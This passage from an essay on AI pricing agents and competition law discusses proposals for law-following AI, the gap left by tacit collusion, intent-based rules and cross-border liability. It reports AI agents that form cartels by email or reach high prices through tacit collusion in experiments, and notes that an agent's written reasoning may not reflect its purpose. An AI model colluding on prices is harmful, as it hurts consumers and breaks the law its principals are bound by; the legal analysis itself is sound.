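These checks all assume that the firm wants to comply. A firm that wants a cartel can delete the instruction, restore the email account and tell its agent to propose a price. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) address that case in *Law-Following AI*, arguing that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when the person giving the orders would benefit. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the argument draws on the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. A human sales manager has to obey the law whatever the employer says, and the employer's legal powers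 over the manager developed on that assumption.

An AI system isn't a legal person, so it currently has no legal duties. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to address this. Legislators could change the law so that it applies directly to AI systems, or developers could train a system to follow the rules that would bind a human in its place, whether or not those rules apply to it.

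That substitution works well for agreements. If a manager may not email a rival to propose a minimum price of $2.15, the agent may not either. Nobody has to decide whether software can have a meeting of minds, because the agent only has to recognise the act of proposing, accepting or hinting at a deal. Claude Opus 5.5 seems to have done this when it repeatedly rejected collusion in the vending-machine games.

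The same substitution permits tacit collusion, which is lawful for a human manager under the Sherman Act. O'Keefe's proposal would therefore prevent cartels that firms order or that agents form by email, but not the high prices in Fish and colleagues' experiments.

Laws that depend on purpose are harder to follow. Kolt and colleagues warn that concepts such as intent may not suit AI systems. The claim against Amazon's Project Nessie survived partly because the FTC alleged an anticompetitive purpose. It is unclear what would count as an agent's purpose, and the agent's written reasoning is unreliable evidence of it. A developer could instead use Panner's test and have the agent refuse any price rise that would be profitable only if rivals followed. But this test is stricter than the Sherman Act, and a developer who adopts it is making competition policy for every customer.

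The agent also needs to know whose law applies. If it reads a rival's message proposing a discount cap and does nothing, its silence alone would not normally make an agreement in the United States, but in the EU the firm might be liable under *Eturas*. An agent that sells in both places could follow the stricter rule everywhere, and it would give up little when that rule only requires a refusal. It would give up much more if a court decides that Amazon's alleged strategy was illegal, because it would then have to forgo price rises that other countries allow.
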